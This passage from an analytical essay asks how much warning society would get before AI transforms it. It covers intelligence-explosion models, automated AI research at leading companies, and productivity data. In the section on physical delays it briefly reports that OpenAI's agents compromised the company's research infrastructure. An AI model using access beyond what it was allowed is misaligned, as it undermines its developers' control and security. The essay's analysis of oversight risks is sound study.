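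Officials may therefore get a warning that nobody else does. The interviewees in Field and colleagues' study generally used "internal" to mean withheld from the public, not necessarily from government agencies. After the cryptographic discoveries, Anthropic says, the two companies promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

The public warning on 2 December was confusing. According to The Rupture Brief, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency, found no immediate and widespread threat. In its own notice the same day, the agency called the discoveries a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information. Both statements could be true, since a threat can be significant without being immediate, but people outside government had no way to check either. The companies had good reason to withhold the details, which could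 have helped attackers.

It is easier to disclose how capable a model is than how it works. Almost all the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed favoured more transparency, but they disagreed about whether governments should set limits that AI must not cross. Sarma and colleagues warn that if outsiders had to rely on indirect signs, their estimates of how far a company had automated its research would be far less reliable than the company's own.

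Suppose the company in the example, whose public system is at 9, had to publish its best internal score every month. The first report would show 11, already past TAI, more than nine months before the internal systems reached RTAI. This works only if test scores indicate a system's potential to change society, which they do imperfectly. Even so, officials and the public could learn that the company's systems were improving so quickly without waiting for a release.

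## Whether automated AI research could shorten the warning period

A company's internal AI systems would probably improve fastest if they did the research themselves. This possibility is the strongest reason to expect RTAI soon after TAI. AI that is good at AI research helps people build better AI, which is even better at AI research, a loop called recursive self-improvement. If the loop became strong enough to keep speeding up without extra chips or staff, it would produce an intelligence explosion.

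### When growth fades and when it runs away

Many recent models of the loop start from an equation that Ord (2026) examines in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*:

dA/dt = k × Aʳ

Here A is how capable AI is, dA/dt is how quickly it improves, and k is a constant. The exponent r determines how much faster AI improves as it becomes more capable.

- If r is less than 1, growth fades. AI keeps improving, but by a smaller percentage each year.
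- If r is exactly 1, growth stays exponential, and every doubling takes the same time.
- If r is more than 1, growth runs away. Each doubling takes less time than the one before, and A becomes infinite on a definite date.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects AI to become infinitely capable. Something the equation leaves out, such as a physical limit, would constrain AI's growth long before the date when the equation predicts infinite capability.

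The size of r depends on two opposing effects. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and A is its efficiency. Doubling A then has the same effect as doubling the number of researchers. This speeds up progress, but by less than a factor of two, because researchers duplicate one another's work. Economists describe this effect with a number λ, which is at most 1. But ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and a second number, β, describes how quickly this happens. So r = 1 + λ − β, and growth runs away if λ is greater than β. With λ at 0.7, for example, growth runs away if β is 0.5 and fades if β is 0.9.

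To illustrate how this would affect the warning period, suppose the invented index of AI's impact follows the same equation and its first doubling after TAI takes two years, as on the accelerated route.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time from TAI to RTAI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41 per cent longer | 10.4 years |
| 1 | The same | 6.6 years |
| 1.5 | 29 per cent shorter | 4.7 years |
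| 2 | Half as long | 3.6 years |

Runaway growth shortens the warning period less than its name suggests. With r at 2, the index would reach infinity four years after TAI, but RTAI would still take 3.6 years to arrive. The feedback mainly shortens the later doublings, and RTAI is only 3.32 doublings after TAI. The warning period can't be shorter than the first doubling, however large r is, so a rapid shift requires progress to be fast already when TAI arrives.

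Automated research could greatly speed up AI development without causing runaway progress. Ord points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year and bring many of the same dangers as a runaway. If society also changed ten times as fast, the accelerated route's 6.6 years would shrink to eight months.

### Thresholds and the length of each round

A small change could turn fading growth into runaway growth, as in Yudkowsky's example of the nuclear reactor, where a little more uranium is enough to turn a dying reaction into a growing one. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, another page that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same comparison. Feedback loops often cause thresholds like this, so steady improvement in test scores doesn't guarantee steady results.

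But a nuclear reaction just past the threshold looks abrupt only because each generation of neutrons is so short. If each generation is 1.001 times the size of the last, the number of neutrons doubles in about 700 generations, which takes minutes at most in a reactor. If AI improved by the same factor each generation, and a generation took three months, doubling would take more than 170 years.

Ord calls the time it takes to go around the loop once the "generation time", and thinks researchers have neglected it. An AI might redesign the software tools around it in seconds, but better methods for the main stage of training take months, and a new way of manufacturing chips could take decades. Ord proves that if generation time can't fall below some minimum, growth can't reach infinity by any fixed date, however much each generation improves on the last.

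An older example from Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI, has no such minimum. In his example, computers double in speed after two years, which makes the AI researchers running on them twice as fast. The next doubling therefore takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Ord thinks it very unlikely that real generation times would fall towards zero like this. He finds it more plausible that growth would climb from a human pace to a machine pace, continue for a while as a much steeper exponential, and then level off.

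A minimum generation time would rule out infinite growth, but not a rapid shift. If each generation took three months and multiplied AI's impact by 2.2, getting from TAI to RTAI would take three generations, or nine months.

A runaway would also be hard to recognise while it was happening. Suppose a measure of AI's ability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. If that pattern continued, the measure would never reach infinity in a finite time, even though the early figures look as if it would. Ord shows that a short stretch of data cannot distinguish the two cases without strong assumptions about the rest of the curve. He suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, which would at least show how close they were to any minimum.

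### Tadepalli's two conditions

If an equation represents ability with a single number, enough weak researchers can match one strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. His model separates capability from efficiency. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power. An AI that gets better at a task it could already do counts as more efficient, not more capable.

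He asks whether progress could keep accelerating if the number of chips and human researchers stayed fixed. For that to happen, AI's efficiency and capability must both improve fast enough, because neither can replace the other. If only efficiency improves, AI does the tasks it can already do ever faster, but research still has to wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the supply of automated research doesn't grow.

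Each condition requires a return above 1. For efficiency, this means that doubling the total research ever done must more than double the work AI does per unit of computing power. For capability, the same doubling must more than double the most that researchers could achieve with unlimited computing power, a limit set by the tasks only humans can do. The lower of the two returns determines whether progress speeds up.

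Tadepalli estimated both returns from recent data. AI became about 2.5 times as efficient each year, judging mainly by the falling cost of running openly available models that reach a fixed score on a science test. Research staff at leading companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. Converted to annual rates with natural logarithms, these figures are 0.92 and 0.86, so the return is 0.92 / 0.86, or 1.07. This is barely above the threshold, and the two rates cover different periods, largely since late 2022 for staff but only April 2024 to November 2025 for running costs.

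Capability was harder to estimate because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli used the length of task that AI completes half the time in METR's tests. That length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributed 46 per cent of the growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. He used the lengths of 96 of METR's tasks to estimate that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. If 40 per cent of the work needed people, one doubling would leave 16 per cent and another about 6 per cent. The resulting return is 3.45, well above the threshold.

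These inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for all six. Both conditions held, and an intelligence explosion occurred, in 49 per cent of the simulations. Only the capability condition held in 37 per cent, only the efficiency condition in 7 per cent, and neither in 7 per cent. Tadepalli chose the ranges of the inputs to span the published evidence, and he warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an intelligence explosion.

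Most of the uncertainty concerns efficiency, which had the lower return in 80 per cent of simulations. Knowing exactly how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all five other inputs would remove only 24 per cent. Explosions occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth. One published estimate implies that AI gets about 9 per cent more efficient each year, and another implies that its efficiency more than triples each year.

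Even when both conditions hold, the acceleration may be gentle. If the lower return is r, each 1 per cent increase in total research raises the rate of progress by r − 1 per cent in the long run. At a return of 1.07, doubling all the research ever done would make progress about 5 per cent faster. At 2.21, the top of the range containing 95 per cent of the simulations, the same doubling would make progress more than twice as fast. An explosion in Tadepalli's sense could therefore lead to either an accelerated or a rapid shift.

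The model counts the computing power that runs AI researchers but not what their experiments use, so it may overestimate how fast research would progress. It also assumes that some tasks always need people. If AI came to do all of the research, or chose research directions much better than any human, progress could be faster than the model predicts.

### What AI researchers expect

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each and asked whether they expected an intelligence explosion. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. They found seven of the 25 through the researchers' publications and eight through conference workshops. Field identified the themes alone, and Anthropic's Claude sorted participants by broad position, so the counts for each position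 are approximate.

Twenty of the 25 considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path towards it, in which AI first helps with programming, then takes over parts of projects, and eventually runs whole projects. They disagreed about what would happen next. Sixteen mentioned technical constraints that might prevent explosive growth, but only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

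Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path through incremental improvements, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas. Both groups have reasons to be biased. People who believe in rapid progress tend to join AI companies, which have investors to impress. Academics work in a culture that rewards criticism, and some fear that colleagues will see them as cranks. But company researchers have also watched earlier objections fail and seen systems that outsiders haven't.

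Not all employees of the companies expected a dramatic change. One thought self-improvement was already happening gradually, and that people were wrong to expect it to start suddenly. Another said AI research might be automated and turn out to be "not that big of a deal". But 17 of the 25 interviewees worried that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it, which is the main danger of a short warning period.

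Asked what would change their minds, the researchers suggested these milestones, among others:

- AI writes 10,000 lines of code without a mistake.
- AI completes projects that would take a person 40 hours.
- AI trains a fairly small language model with very little human help.
- AI makes researchers ten times as productive.
- AI learns to judge which research ideas are good, even in a field it hasn't trained on.
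- AI invents a new way to refine models after their main training, and shows that it works on a large model.

Some also mentioned the discovery of new algorithms, which AI has since achieved, most famously for 3-SAT. The last milestone on the list seems further off. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test in which AI models tried to match a recent human invention of this kind without having seen it. The invention is a way to teach a model from its own mistakes. Even with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time for experiments, the best attempts achieved only 15 per cent of its performance gains. The test covered only one invention, and others might be easier or harder for AI.

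### What the companies have measured

Public tests can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, as Anthropic acknowledges, so the best evidence must come from inside the companies. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026), Favaro and Wright divided Anthropic's research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it took, and used Anthropic's own models to rate how far AI had automated it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how long OpenAI's AI agents work for its research staff. Google DeepMind tracks its models on an internal capability index, and Decrypt reported the results in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

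In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) instead tested how well Claude Opus 5.5 could design experiments and draw conclusions on eight open-ended research problems, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. They compared Claude's work on each problem with the best attempt by any of 24 human experts.

| Source | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Favaro and Wright | Share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude led, under human supervision | 26 per cent in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February |
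| OpenAI | Working time of AI agents compared with that of people | 3.1 agent workdays for each human workday in mid-August |
| Google DeepMind | Rate of progress on its capability index | Steady, with no significant speed-up by October |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Efficiency with experimental computing power | 2.3 times that of the best human attempts, doubling about every three months since December 2025 |
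| Owen and Bye | Gains from AI's inventions compared with those from a human one | At most 15 per cent |

Most of these figures measure how much work AI does or how well it does it, not how much it speeds up progress. If Claude did its 26 per cent of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). For a tenfold speed-up, Claude would have to do 90 per cent of the work instantly. OpenAI's agents may work three times as long as its staff, but people still intervened in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents also did very little of the high-level planning.

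Google DeepMind's index is the only measure in the table that tracks the pace of progress. It rose steadily even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. A human still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company attributed the above-trend score of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment.

In November, however, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, considered recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities. This doesn't necessarily contradict the October report. AI could be contributing a lot but only making up for ideas getting harder to find, so that progress is steady and would be slower without it. Kavukcuoglu's comments also came a month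 later, and a company can release models more often without improving them faster.

*How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found no appreciable overall acceleration in the public record of new algorithms by August 2026. This was surprising, because researchers had reported in January that a simple AI model had advanced the state of the art on all five problems they tried, at trivial cost. The paper's finding predates the algorithms that AI discovered in October.

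The highest estimate of actual speed comes from staff at Anthropic, who told METR in October that, in their judgement, the pace had roughly doubled. Anthropic told METR that it redacted information that could help other developers go faster, so companies may be least willing to share the best evidence of acceleration.

These measurements suggest that AI research is speeding up modestly, if at all, while AI's share of the work is growing very quickly. Both can be true because automation increases overall speed only a little until few human tasks remain. If AI research reaches that point, it could speed up much faster than recent progress would suggest.

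### Chips, experiments and physical delays

The loop can still only go as fast as its slowest essential part allows, a limit computer scientists call Amdahl's law. At Anthropic, human review became the main constraint once Claude was writing most of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Suppose thinking and programming take 60 per cent of the time in a research project, and running experiments takes the rest. Even if AI did the thinking and programming instantly, the project would go only 2.5 times as fast.

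Experiments are slow largely because computing power is scarce. Eleven of the 25 interviewees mentioned it as a possible limit, and OpenAI expects it to matter more as other obstacles disappear. The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's most extreme scenario, full recursive self-improvement, only computing power would limit the pace. But researchers can get more from the same chips by choosing experiments better, which TasteVal measures. If AI needed less than half as much computing power as the best experts to get the same result, the chip shortage would slow research less than the 2.5-fold limit suggests.

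Safety concerns can also slow the loop. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Further restrictions in August cut the computing power for experiments on its Astra model, but some of the research moved elsewhere, with about 85 per cent of that computing power going to other models.

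Physical processes set firmer limits. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated researchers who chose which hypotheses to test. When each test took 100 times as long, even a researcher who always picked the best available hypothesis needed about 95 times as long to finish. The simulation assumed that intelligence can't shorten a test, so it isn't evidence for that assumption. Some evidence also comes from real laboratories. A report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, found that scientists use AI a great deal but that it helps less in the laboratory.

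These delays slow AI's effects on the world more than they slow AI research, most of which happens on computers. An AI could improve its successor's code overnight, but it would still have to wait for cells to grow and builders to finish a factory. Since RTAI means change on the scale of the industrial revolution, the warning period could last much longer than the research that leads to RTAI.

### What the loop does to the four shifts

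Automated research makes the incremental shift less likely, because a steady pace would require research to get harder just fast enough to cancel out AI's growing help. Google DeepMind's index suggests this can happen, at least for a while. If AI's help grows faster than the difficulty of the research, the shift is more likely to be accelerated.

A rapid shift requires a much larger speed-up. To cut the accelerated route's 6.6 years to ten months, AI's impact on society would have to grow about eight times as fast from the moment TAI arrived. None of the companies has reported a speed-up close to that in its research, let alone in AI's impact on society. But Claude's share of Anthropic's research and development rose from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months, so a low speed-up in late 2026 is weak evidence about the speed-up a few years later.

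AI able to automate research would have to come before the more powerful AI it helps to build, so the loop doesn't seem to lead to a radical shift by itself. But the shifts depend on the order in which society changes, rather than the order of inventions. AI research employs relatively few people, so a system that transformed only their work would be narrowly transformative at most, and everyone else might notice very little.

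Suppose AI starts to automate AI research when its potential on the invented index is only 5, and its potential then doubles every three months, reaching 10 after three months and 100 after 13. Suppose also that people feel the effects of each new system a year after it is built. They feel change on the scale of electrification in month 15, two months after the first system capable of RTAI is built. They feel the effects of that system in month 25, so the shift is rapid, but society still has ten months between the two changes.

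But a much more capable system might spread much faster. If the effects of the RTAI system took one month to appear instead of a year, they would arrive in month 14, before people had felt the effects of TAI. The shift would be radical, even though each system had improved gradually on the last and nobody had kept any of them secret. The physical delays make this less likely, since a more capable AI can't remove all of them.

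A single round of improvement could also take AI from transformative to radically transformative. Ord worries that larger jumps from one release to the next would leave people no chance to learn from AI of intermediate power. To make such a jump, a company whose public system scored just below 10 on the index would have to make its next one more than ten times as powerful. That is far more than any measured step between recent models, but a company could produce the same result by not releasing its intermediate systems.

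AI companies have so far made some warning more likely by selling many of the tools that help with their own research, which are also useful for other work. According to The Next Web, Claude Code, the programming tool that Anthropic's researchers use, accounts for 4.5 per cent of all public code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. As long as companies keep releasing such tools and people have time to adopt them, automated research should change other jobs before it produces RTAI. If either condition fails, AI that automates research could exist for months without the public having any warning.

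## Whether today's AI already counts as transformative

Every route to a radical shift, whether through a jump in technology, a secret project or automated research, starts from a society that AI has not yet changed as much as electricity did. If AI has already changed society that much, a radical shift is impossible by definition, because RTAI can no longer arrive without TAI before it. The question is then which of the other three shifts is under way.

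In 2024, Gruetzemacher and three colleagues linked the term TAI to generative AI in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, suggesting that TAI may have begun. They made the suggestion in passing, without checking it against the definition. A footnote adds that AI is emerging over months and years, whereas farming and steam took decades or centuries. In 2022, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone had listed as an open question whether wide use of the AI that existed then would amount to TAI. Models have improved greatly since, so the question is worth revisiting.

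### How much of life AI has reached

TAI has to affect most important aspects of life. AI already reaches many people, with OpenAI reporting 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. AI now writes most of the code at leading AI companies. In science, as Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, OpenAI appears to have resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids move, and biologists use DeepMind's AlphaFold to study proteins.

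The effects on education are mixed. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* reports a trial in which eight weeks with an AI tutor raised maths scores by more than a typical year of progress. But *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, a study at an American university, found that access to an AI tutor lowered grades. In politics, Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* reports a count for the 2026 midterm elections more than 3,000 times the count for 2024.

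Estimates of how many firms use AI differ, and wide use doesn't imply deep use. About 18 per cent of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, according to Census Bureau data in Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (2026). Around the same time, *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries, and American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* reports that 69 per cent of those businesses used AI. Firm size may explain part of the gap, since *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) finds that larger firms are generally more likely to use AI. But a firm can count as a user if one manager drafts emails with a chatbot. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed American executives and found adoption "widespread but shallow".

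AI has had even less effect outside work. Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, calls it "still a rounding error in everyday life". He had just spent a few weeks away for his wedding, when he could easily have not thought about AI at all. The people he describes know it as a better search engine or a way to make amusing pictures. AI has not yet changed life for most of them as much as electricity did when it changed how people lit their homes, kept their food and travelled to work.

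Jobs have changed mainly for people at the start of their careers. Soto and colleagues cite early evidence that firms are hiring fewer young workers rather than dismissing those they already employ. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson expects AI to affect entry-level jobs but still sees "no sign of economy-wide job destruction", according to Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026). Some companies blame AI for their redundancies, but the economist Ilian Mihov, quoted in Feng's *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (2026), calls this an excuse for having hired too many people during and after the pandemic. As a counterexample, he cites radiology, where hospitals want more doctors than before because AI lets each one handle more scans.

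### What people could still undo

TAI's effects also have to be practically irreversible, like those of electricity. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out that getting rid of electricity now would very likely cause catastrophic loss of life.

Some of what AI has brought is permanent in this sense. Nobody can recall an open-weight model from the people who have downloaded it. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) contrasts this with nuclear fission, which requires rare materials and complex infrastructure. Mathematicians also can't unlearn the proofs that AI has found.

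A model stored on a hard drive doesn't by itself change how people live. If every generative AI service shut down tomorrow, programmers would work more slowly, students would write essays without help from AI, and companies would have to rehire some customer service staff. This would be expensive and unpopular, but most of these people managed without generative AI four years ago. Data centre owners would lose a great deal of money because they have invested so much. The five largest cloud companies spent about $380 billion on capital investment in 2025, and Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* gives an estimate of $755 billion for 2026. Investors therefore have a strong reason to resist a shutdown, but that doesn't make everyone else dependent on AI.

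Dependence could grow as people lose skills. Soto and colleagues warn that if AI takes over the tasks firms used to give junior staff, young workers may miss the chance to learn on the job. After fifteen years of this, a profession might not have enough experienced people left to return to its old way of working. But OpenAI released ChatGPT only about four years ago, so there has been little time for this to happen.

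### The productivity figures

A pervasive rise in productivity is the main indicator of transformative AI, and American productivity has risen. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour in nonfarm businesses grew at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. Quarterly figures are noisy, and the bureau's preliminary estimate was 3.6 per cent. Growth over the whole year was 2.4 per cent, revised up from the preliminary 2.1 per cent in the bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

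| Period | Growth in output per hour, per cent a year |
|---|---|
| 1947 to late 2026 | 2.2 |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5 |
| Late 2019 to late 2026 | 2.3 |

Recent growth is therefore much faster than in the 2010s but ordinary for the past eighty years. It is also uneven. Over the latest year, output per hour rose 5 per cent in nonfinancial corporations but fell slightly in manufacturing.

Some economists think AI is already raising productivity. Brynjolfsson said so in a Financial Times essay, summarised by SmarterX, after early figures put productivity growth in 2025 at 2.7 per cent. Alex Imas had written that gains in individual firms weren't yet visible in national statistics, but he changed his mind in a March 2026 update to *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* because of a large upward revision to the data. The best evidence for this view may come from the information sector,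 where productivity has grown much faster since generative AI appeared than it usually does, and much faster than in the economy overall (St. Louis Fed, *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector*, 2026).

Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, attributes the rise to the pandemic instead. On this account, firms had held on to more staff than they needed, and output per hour went up as they let the surplus go. Huxiu's *美国生产率增长非AI驱动，财政决策或存万亿级债务风险* (2026) describes three pieces of evidence he offers:

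- A fall in the growth of labour input is enough to explain the whole acceleration since 2022, leaving nothing for technology to explain.
- Total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra labour and capital don't account for, rose by only 0.07 per cent in the year to early 2026, after adjusting for how intensively firms used their staff and equipment. Output per hour rose by 2.5 per cent.
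- Across industries, the hoarding of staff during the pandemic helps to predict productivity growth, but none of six measures of exposure to AI does so with statistical significance.

This is strong evidence that AI didn't cause most of the acceleration, but weaker evidence that it had no effect, since a small effect is hard to detect by comparing a limited number of industries. Luck's figures also end before the strong third quarter. Carollo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion because productivity growth mostly picked up before generative AI had spread.

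Jason Furman, a former White House economic adviser, takes a middle position. Feng reports his estimate that AI may have added about half a percentage point in total to productivity since 2019. If productivity had kept growing at 1.5 per cent a year after 2019 instead of 2.3, output per hour would now be about 5 per cent lower, so Furman's estimate implies that AI accounts for roughly a tenth of the improvement. AI's contribution is small, but steam raised output per worker by only about 1 per cent in the seventy years before 1830.

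### Why measured gains come late

The figures could also understate the changes AI has already started. Soto and colleagues describe the usual sequence for a general purpose technology. It gets better and cheaper, then firms invest in it and adopt it, and productivity rises across the economy only after that. Firms have to connect the technology to their own systems, and speeding up one task helps little if the next one is slow, as in AI research.

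Productivity can fall at first when companies adopt a new technology, a pattern economists call the J-curve. Companies pay staff for hours spent learning the technology and redesigning their work around it, and those hours produce nothing to sell. The new ways of working are a valuable asset, but national statistics often miss them. Furman thinks some firms have hired people to explore AI but haven't benefited yet, most are barely using it, and perhaps 10 per cent have worked out how to gain a lot from it.

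Average productivity can rise only slightly even when some firms gain a lot from AI. In a hypothetical economy of 100 equally large firms, 10 have become 20 per cent more productive with AI, 30 are experimenting and have become 5 per cent less productive, and 60 haven't changed. Average productivity is up by (10 × 20 − 30 × 5) / 100, or 0.5 per cent. If the 30 experimenting firms then catch up with the leaders, the average gain rises to (40 × 20) / 100, or 8 per cent, even if nobody has improved the AI.

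Some gains are also hard to measure. Statisticians often infer the output of service firms from their revenue. If a translation agency uses AI to translate twice as many pages and halves its price, its revenue stays the same. Unless the price statistics reflect the lower price, its output also seems unchanged.

All these explanations would fit equally well if AI's effects were going to stay small. A lag could explain weak figures during a transformation, but it isn't evidence that one is coming. Comparing industries should help, because AI's effects ought to appear first where people use it most. Soto and colleagues found that productivity has grown faster in the industries most exposed to AI, but the differences have been fairly consistent over time. The St. Louis Fed's result is more encouraging, though it covers only one of the industries in their high-exposure group.

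### Transformation under way, or normal technology

The best case that TAI has arrived is that the transformation is already more or less locked in, as the industrial revolution may have been by 1810. This case doesn't depend on the latest productivity figures. Electricity took decades to produce sector-wide gains in American factories, but it would be odd to say that it started to transform the country only once economists could measure those gains. AI already has well over a billion users, and some of its products can't be recalled. Furman thinks people are using only a fraction of what existing models can do, so productivity would keep rising even if AI stopped improving today.

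The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a slower process, a view they introduced in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they and Rishi Bommasani call advanced AI "a transformative general-purpose technology", but expect people and organisations to limit the pace of change more than the technology does. AI may make drug discovery much faster, for example, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators find a safe way to shorten them. People also resist some technologies that work well, such as self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

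Adoption so far gives this view some support. The historian Lee Vinsel argues in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026) that people are taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable". Lambert, who thinks the revolution could take a century, also stresses that society strongly resists change.

But the word "normal" makes the disagreement look larger than it is. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity as a normal technology, and electricity is the standard example of TAI. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan describes AI as transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution, which would make it RTAI. The normal technology view is therefore close to a forecast of an incremental shift. It doesn't rule out a faster shift, since Narayanan expects the framework to hold unless there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement.

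A more cautious position is that AI has shown only the *potential* to transform society. Brynjolfsson himself spoke of creating "the potential to have massive productivity gains" in Wells's *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (2026). Carollo and colleagues find that AI seems to have all the marks of a general purpose technology: it is spreading widely, it leads to related innovations, and it keeps improving. They think large, lasting effects on productivity are likely, but most of the transition is still to come. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, doubted even the potential for very large gains, but he was writing in 2024 about the tasks that models of the time were meant to do.

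The evidence best fits the view that AI in late 2026 has the potential to change life as much as electricity did, but has so far realised only a small part of that potential. This is enough for TAI to have arrived under Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's final definition as worded, but not if TAI means a change that society has already gone through, which is the meaning that matters for warning.

### Which shift the present pace resembles

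The date of TAI's arrival affects which shifts are still possible. In the reconstructed definitions, a rapid shift brings RTAI within about a year of TAI. If TAI arrived by 2024, RTAI would have had to arrive by now for the shift to count as rapid. It hasn't, so a rapid shift would no longer be possible.

| When TAI arrived | Shifts still possible |
|---|---|
| By 2024 | Incremental or accelerated |
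| In late 2026 | Incremental, accelerated or rapid |
| Not yet | All four |

People who say that transformative AI arrived early must therefore accept that there is a fairly long warning period, while those who think AI has changed little so far have to take every shift seriously, including the radical one. This may seem surprising, because sceptics about AI's present effects are often the least worried about sudden change.

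The pace of change looks different on different measures. Investment by the largest cloud companies is roughly doubling in a year, and the capabilities of the best models are improving faster than they did before 2024. Both trends resemble an accelerated shift. Productivity, however, is growing at close to its long-run average, which is at most the start of an incremental shift. Investors clearly expect this to change. Windfall Trust describes a model of the investment boom in which average economic growth rises from 2 to 7 per cent. But investors can be wrong, and they may already be having doubts. Feng reports that the seven largest American technology companies lost about $800 billion in value on 23 July 2026 amid worries about their spending.

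It would take years to tell from productivity figures alone whether the shift under way was incremental or accelerated. Suppose AI adds 0.25 percentage points to productivity growth in 2026. On an incremental route, it would add the same amount every year, while on an accelerated route its contribution would double every two years, to 0.5 points in 2028 and 1 point in 2030. The difference in 2028 would be 0.25 points, less than the latest revision to the annual figure. By 2030 it would be 0.75 points and probably visible, but more than half of the accelerated route's 6.6 years would be over.

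Other data could show sooner whether AI is already transformative. In June, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched a dashboard to track whether AI is causing economic growth to take off. It builds on six signs proposed by the economist William Nordhaus, including faster productivity growth and a rising share of income going to the owners of capital. The dashboard's page, *Tracking the economic singularity*, reports "no decisive evidence of takeoff at present". One of the signs has since become a little stronger, as the share of business output that goes to workers fell to 52.7 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. However, that share started falling long before generative AI, so only a clear change in its rate of decline would be good evidence of an effect from AI.

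Soto and colleagues suggest watching for a widening productivity gap between industries that are more and less exposed to AI, and for lasting changes in employment among the most exposed workers. These gaps should widen by about the same amount each year on an incremental route, and by a growing amount each year on an accelerated one. A rapid shift should be obvious without careful statistics. Makrehchi proposes asking whether labour markets, schools and laws adapt to AI within years or are overwhelmed within months. So far, nothing has been large enough to overwhelm them.

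### How much comfort the label gives

Deciding that TAI has arrived would rule out a radical shift, but it would not make future change any less abrupt. An overnight jump in AI's impact from 9 to 100 on the invented index would be radical, while a jump from 11 to 100 would count as rapid, even though society would have had hardly any more notice.

The effects of AI that people can already see matter here if people treat them as a reason to expect larger ones, but people can take AI seriously without doing so. In February 2026, according to Huxiu, the US Congressional Budget Office added gains from AI to its baseline economic forecast for the first time and raised its estimates of federal revenue as a result. Luck objects that the gains may never come. But even if the forecast is right, the office has treated AI as one more influence on economic growth and budgeted for a modest boost, which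 doesn't prepare it for change on the scale of the industrial revolution.

Attention to AI safety can also fade. Gruetzemacher and his colleagues ran their strategy game 43 times between 2020 and 2024. In some games, governments took strong action on safety early and then moved on to other goals, and most players failed to see how their early choices would limit what they could do about RTAI. The designers built the game so that companies would get ahead of passive governments, so it can't show how real governments will behave. But the players generally knew much more about AI than the public does, and many worked in the field.

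Treating today's AI as a forerunner of RTAI could also be a mistake, since most earlier transformations led to nothing as large as the industrial revolution. But a government can use the warning it has without being sure. The visible effects of AI have already given it reasons to collect better data, arrange outside audits and rehearse its decisions, and it would not have had those reasons if RTAI had come first. Rehearsal seems to help even when it doesn't remove the surprise. Gruetzemacher and his colleagues had spent years simulating rapid progress and were still emotionally unprepared when it appeared in a product with little warning, but they were able to revise their expectations and change their plans.
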